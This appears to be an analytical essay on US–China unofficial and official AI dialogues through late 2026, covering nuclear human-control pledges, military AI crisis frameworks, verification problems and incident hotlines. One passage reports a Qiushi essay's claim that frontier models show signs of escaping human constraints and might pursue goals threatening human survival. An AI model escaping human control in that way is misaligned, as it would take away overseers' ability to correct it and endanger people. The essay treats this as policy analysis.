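At the January 2025 Brookings webinar, Kahl said that human control of nuclear launch decisions was one of the areas of agreement that emerged in the Track II talks, and that "we're proud to say" Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima. His wording suggested that the talks had led to the endorsement, though he did not say so directly. Andrew Forrest, the donor, went further, saying that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

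Forrest's version does not fit the dates. The American glossary came out only eleven weeks before Lima. Sullivan writes that the joint statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the governments had started work on it before anyone outside the dialogue could read a definition.

Kahl's version is at least possible. He and Hass reported the nuclear understanding in April, seven months before the presidents' statement in Lima. Their description was close to the Lima text, since both concern the decision to use nuclear weapons rather than everything leading up to it. CISS and Brookings also sent summaries of their talks to their governments, so officials could have known about the understanding before April. But the resemblance is weak evidence, because there are few ways to say that people should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

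The idea was US policy before it was a Track II understanding. The Pentagon adopted it in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, when Kahl was a senior official there, and Sullivan was promoting it publicly by June 2023. It quite likely came into the unofficial talks from the US government, rather than the other way round.

That leaves China as the government the dialogue might have influenced. If reactive devaluation was part of the problem at Woodside, it would plausibly have helped for well-connected Chinese scholars to report that they also thought the principle was sound, because Beijing could then treat it as something other than an American proposal. American officials could also have learned from the Track II understanding that the sentence was worth pursuing after the failure at Woodside.

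In Seoul in September, China declined to endorse human control, five months after Hass and Kahl had announced that Chinese experts accepted it. The refusal may have had more to do with the broader wording or the setting than with the principle. Sullivan says that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and that a bilateral deal with Washington would show a difference between Moscow and Beijing. Because the experts had already agreed before Seoul, their agreement does not by itself explain what changed between September and November.

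The pledge can also be explained without Track II. Sullivan had his channel to Wang Yi. Biden was about to leave office and this was his last meeting with Xi, which gave both sides a deadline. Chinese diplomats had already told the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, according to experts whom GZERO Media consulted, so the pledge was not a very large step. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the official meeting in Geneva, though the Americans had been asking for the pledge since before Woodside. Even if an unofficial channel did matter, it may not have been the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, held a workshop with Chinese participants in 2024 on preventing nuclear mistakes, according to its summary of a later meeting (NTI 2026).

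People who were well placed to credit the dialogue have not done so. Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable but "no substitute" for talks between governments, and he doesn't connect them to the statement. As a former official, he may prefer to credit officials. Sun doesn't have that motive, and he works at CISS, which would benefit if the dialogue were credited, but his account of the 2024 consensus places it after Geneva and leaves out Track II. In Lima, Sullivan said he could not speak to China's decision-making, and Chinese officials have not explained it.

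At most, the dialogue may have made an existing American proposal a little easier for Beijing to accept. It did not originate the proposal, and there is no good evidence that the Lima statement depended on it. Settling the question would require evidence of what CISS told the Chinese government about the nuclear understanding, when it did so, and whether anyone preparing for Lima read it. A Chinese or American negotiator could also confirm that the unofficial talks had helped.

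### The gap over artificial general intelligence

At the same webinar, Hass raised a disagreement that the teams had not resolved. He had the impression that the Chinese participants were more skeptical than the Americans about when or whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Jacquelyn Schneider defined AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. She worried that governments would let such a system make the largest decisions, including whether to start or escalate a war.

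Dong Ting of CISS agreed there was a gap and attributed it partly to philosophy. She said Chinese thought treats intelligence as something people accumulate through experience and never complete, while Western thought is more comfortable with the idea of reaching an absolute. She also said Chinese startups built applications because they had less patient investors than American ones and needed to make money quickly. This commercial explanation is more convincing, since plenty of Western researchers are skeptics too. Dong added that many Chinese experts expected a breakthrough within about five years but doubted that large language models were the only way to get there.

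Lu Chuanying, speaking for himself, said more bluntly that the current technical path would not lead to AGI. Xiao Qian said Chinese scientists were arguing fiercely about it. So what Hass had heard in the dialogue depended partly on who took part. Schneider thought the forecasts mattered less than what leaders believed, because a government might delegate decisions to a system once it thought the system was good enough, whether or not it was.

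By late 2026, Chinese public statements had changed a good deal. Lu writes in the June CISS collection that states must treat AGI as "a strategic issue". He has not withdrawn his doubts about language models, and he warns that the United States may be committing too heavily to one technical path. He also notes that China's strategy documents still do not use the term AGI. Xiao points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026) that the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun discussing AGI in public.

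China's leaders have mostly talked about control. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The translation is from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that opposes building superintelligence.

On November 16, 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, in which Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this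 the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, but cautions against reading the essay as a change of policy.

The gap Hass described has therefore narrowed, though more on the danger of AI than on forecasts of AGI. An official can fear losing control of AI without believing that AGI is close or that language models will produce it. Despite this fear, Qing Yuan's essay does not call for slowing down, a remedy an American might expect. It blames "individual countries" and their export controls for the lack of trust that has stalled cooperation on military AI. The Chinese delegation said something similar in Geneva. A companion article on Qiushi's website, *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), recommends that countries first build trust on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster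 relief.

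## Military AI proposals and the return of government talks, 2025–2026

The companion article on Qiushi's website recommended that the two countries begin with climate warnings and disaster relief and leave harder subjects for later. Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already started on one of the hardest subjects. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson proposed a method for analyzing crises that AI-enabled military systems might cause, and Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian each wrote a reply. CISS posted Xiao's reply (2025) on November 18, 2025, so the paper dates from about then. Hass is not one of its authors.

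### A crisis in four phases

Sisson's main concern is harm to civilians. She wants the two governments to make AI-powered crises less likely, which she calls governance, and to limit the damage when one happens anyway, which she calls preparedness. To show where the governments might step in, she divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response.

A hypothetical accident shows how the phases fit together. One country flies a patrol drone over a disputed stretch of sea, using software to tell warships from civilian ships. A solar storm distorts the drone's signals, and the software mistakes a ferry for a warship. This mistake is the initiation phase. Sisson's list of technical failures includes natural interference and errors in the AI model, which engineers may or may not be able to identify. People can also start a crisis, either when a government uses a system to disrupt or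 destroy something or when someone does so by accident or without permission.

The drone then jams the ferry's navigation (the action), and the ferry hits a reef, drowning a hundred passengers (the effect). In the response phase, the ferry's government can only rescue survivors, or it can also confront the drone's owner or retaliate. If it sends AI-enabled aircraft to chase the drones away, those can fail too, and the crisis may escalate.

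The most useful part of this scheme is its distinction between initiation and action. The government that lost the ferry sees a foreign drone jam a ship full of civilians. It can't see that a solar storm caused the jamming, which would look the same if a hacker or an admiral had caused it.

Since the two governments can't deal with every possible accident at once, Sisson offers three ways to rank them. One is to multiply an accident's probability by its seriousness. Suppose the ferry accident has a one in twenty chance of happening in a given year and would kill a hundred people, for an expected toll of five deaths. If AI in a nuclear warning system has a one in a million chance of starting a war that kills fifty million, the expected toll is fifty, and the warning system deserves attention first. But if the true chance is one in a hundred million, the expected toll falls to half a death,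 and the ferry comes first. Nobody can tell which of those two probabilities is right, and Sisson concedes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate them.

Governments could instead count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis. Patrol drones would probably score high because it is easy to imagine them going wrong, though the count would depend partly on what the person making the list could think of. Or governments could start with whichever system is closest to being ready for use. That also favors patrol drones, since militaries already use software to recognize targets.

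Sisson says there is no basis for trusting any of these methods more than the others, and that governments could combine them or give extra weight to civilian harm. The methods therefore can't settle an argument between two governments that want different things at the top of the list. She closes with a more modest claim, that the model should help well-intentioned people prepare for "when the time is right".

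### What outsiders cannot see

Kahl liked the framework but thought that agreeing on priorities might be easier than verifying compliance. He notes that arms control has worked badly when inspectors struggle to tell military technology from civilian. With AI, the same hacking tool can sit on a company's network or an army's, and a drone that runs AI software looks just like one that doesn't. Satellites that can photograph a missile silo can't show what software a drone runs. An inspector with enough access to check the software would also learn how to defeat it, so neither military is likely to allow that access.

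Kahl therefore looked for "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth having even without verification. He suggested that the two militaries:

- tell each other in advance about exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and share safety lessons afterwards;
- agree on how to communicate when an AI-enabled system does something unintended;
- require a person to authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when one side's jets intercept the other's;
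- promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications.

He also proposed exchanging principles for testing military AI, but not code, and protecting official channels against faked voices and messages. The last proposal addresses a concern about deepfakes that he and Hass had raised in April 2024.

Some of these measures would be more reliable than others. A country whose drone has accidentally sunk a ferry has its own reason to follow an agreed procedure and call, because it badly wants the other side to believe it was an accident. The promise about human authorization is much weaker, because a pilot who watches a foreign drone fire can't tell whether a person approved the shot. That promise might not even cover the ferry accident, since a jammer may not count as a weapon. Kahl seems aware of such gaps, because he also wanted the two sides to define what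 counts as accidental or unauthorized disruption.

### The Chinese replies

Sun found a weakness in each of Sisson's methods. Probabilities cannot be calculated without data on real failures, scenario lists are always incomplete, and a focus on mature technology could miss a technology that advances suddenly. He would give priority to systems close to deployment and monitor the rest. He also wanted militaries to keep detailed logs of AI errors so that engineers could separate a model's own failures from those with outside causes.

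Sun would require a person to approve or supervise an AI system's decisions in nuclear command and lethal targeting, but he would let some surveillance and logistics systems run without constant supervision. That exemption might cover the patrol drone, a surveillance system that caused a hundred deaths. Sun also warns that the person "in the loop" often does little more than give formal approval. He argues that a government should be able to demonstrate that its human control is real. This raises Kahl's problem, because a convincing demonstration would reveal how the system works.

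Xiao hardly discussed the phases. She described US–China competition over AI as a security dilemma and blamed much of it on Washington, including its policy of "small yards with high fences", the rule that Hass and Balin had quoted with approval in 2019. She saw rebuilding basic trust as the only way forward. Among other steps, she wanted both countries to mark out the sensitive areas where they won't cooperate, stop expanding them, and work together on AI safety outside them.

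Both Chinese authors call for "red lines" but use the term differently. Sun's are military uses of AI that the major powers would give up, while Xiao's are subjects to be excluded from cooperation. An American official who heard both could easily mistake them for a single Chinese proposal.

Kahl and Xiao disagree more deeply about whether trust has to come first. Kahl's measures are for rivals who expect to stay rivals. He has the better argument here, because Xiao's own account of the two countries gives little reason to expect trust soon. The two presidents also reached the Lima statement, which she cites as a precedent, without much trust.

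### Cyberattacks and human control

Sisson returned to the subject in September 2026 with Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, another participant in the dialogue. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings, presents an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), both authors were worried about cyberattacks that software starts or escalates without anyone deciding to.

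One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity on a network. The other country could interpret the response as an attack and retaliate before either government knows what happened. If the network belongs to a nuclear command system, leaders may have only minutes to work out whether the other side acted deliberately.

Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Kahl had gone further a year earlier by asking both countries to promise not to use AI against nuclear command at all. Sisson's rule is probably easier for a military to accept, but it would still allow a general to order such an attack.

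Jiang proposed that AI never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and wanted protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also called for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The glossary teams had deliberately avoided shared definitions, but Jiang is right to ask for one because a pledge that both governments sign must mean the same thing to each.

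A serious problem with the hotline is that China may not answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. In Jiang's scenario, they would have only minutes. A hotline would help most if the country that had the accident made the call, but in 2023 that country was China, which did not answer.

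### What Hass wanted from the governments

Hass gave his own advice in the July 2026 Brookings podcast, which he and Edelman recorded at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing that May to hold official talks on AI. Hass reasoned that the two presidents, who expected to meet again in September, would not have raised hopes unless they wanted to show some progress by then.

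He wanted diplomats to agree on an agenda, and on what a meeting could achieve, before they met, to avoid another failure like Geneva in 2024. He thought the issue that most animated both sides was AI's ability to amplify cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Edelman added the risk of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but called it "a pretty tall order" for the two presidents to discuss something so sensitive.

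Hass also expected official talks to progress as unevenly as the unofficial ones had. This is plausible, but it makes his advice hard to test, because supporters can describe any fruitless meeting as a temporary lull.

Hass had made his case about the idea of an AI race in 2019. In the podcast, Edelman, rather than Hass, called the arms race "an unhelpful frame". Edelman's larger point, which Hass called "a great point", was that rivals who are racing still have to talk because AI could destabilize their relationship.

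### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

The official AI dialogue had been dormant for two years when Presidents Trump and Xi took it up again in May 2026. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), China had raised AI as a general area for cooperation when the two met in South Korea in October 2025, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and had not followed up by early May. Later that month in Beijing, the presidents agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to Xiao and colleagues.

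China and the United States held a first session on AI in September, during their eighth round of trade consultations, in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two countries agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's bulletin *Urgent* (2026). Talks on military matters and trade were also continuing, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

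Hass had therefore read the May announcement correctly. The two governments' descriptions of the talks had also moved closer since 2023, when the Chinese announcement didn't mention risk, but they still used different names. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the presidents had agreed on that term. Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". The difference may be harmless, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. But many people use the term for AI far beyond human ability, which doesn't exist yet, so a channel for incidents with that kind of AI would have none to report.

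In a speech on November 10, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The glossaries' different definitions of "loss of control" will also matter for the channel.

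Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement Bessent described is much broader than the one reached in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

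How far Bessent went beyond that depends on which of his statements one uses. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The patrol drone would violate the first version but not the other two, because jamming one ship is not a major operation. Kahl wanted human authorization in these small encounters, where an accident is most likely to start a crisis. "Involved" could also mean anything from ordering a strike to giving the formal approval that Sun warned about.

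It is unclear whether the November round of the official AI dialogue took place. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would "advance" the dialogue, and the Reuters report on his interview mentions only the presidents' agreement. Brookings scheduled an online event for November 23, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

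### The case against talking

Kahl's paper explains why nobody could verify most of what the two governments might promise. Edelman responds that the talks don't depend on trust, because both countries fear stumbling into a war. That argument works for warnings about accidents, which help the country that sends them, but not for promises to keep a human in charge of weapons, such as the Shenzhen agreement, because a military might gain an advantage by secretly breaking them.

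Another objection is that official talks turn into an exchange of complaints, as Hass and Webster had feared before Geneva. Hass proposes an agreed agenda to prevent this, but including AI in the trade talks makes it harder to keep other disputes out. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers. The meeting still went ahead, so the dispute over chips does not prevent all agreement on AI. This may be because the trade talks offer Beijing other gains, such as lower tariffs.

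Hass saw cyberattacks as a promising subject for talks, but they have also become a source of complaint. In the same interview in which he praised the agreement, Bessent alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models had played a role in cyberattacks. Even if both governments fear hackers, they could spend a meeting accusing each other of helping them.

MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal for a narrower exchange between technical experts would avoid some of this. Hass did not address it in the podcast, and it fits fairly well with his advice, since a meeting about how to test models would have a clear agenda. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices is similar. But Edelman noted that "intergovernmental" meetings generally leave out companies, so an exchange between government experts could miss the people who know the models best. Engineers also cannot decide whether software may start a cyberattack,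 because that decision belongs to political and military leaders.

Hass raised the doubt about Track II, telling Edelman that he had heard it both in government and since leaving. Edelman conceded that unofficial experts can never claim more access than officials have, but he hoped they could contribute better ideas. He compared them to a UN cybersecurity group he had taken part in, whose conclusions governments were free to adopt or ignore.

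The governments have not yet said which they are doing. In mid-September, AsiaOne reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals. The presidents agreed on an incident channel about two weeks after Jiang's call for a hotline was published, so his article probably came too late to put it on the agenda. Kahl suggested incident procedures early enough to have done so, but hotlines are among the oldest ideas in arms control, and officials could have thought of one on their own.

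Unofficial experts may be more useful for the work that follows an announcement. Trump and Xi have reportedly promised human involvement in military decisions, but someone still has to determine which decisions this covers and how much involvement it requires. The Brookings and CISS teams have already spent several years comparing what the two countries mean by human control.
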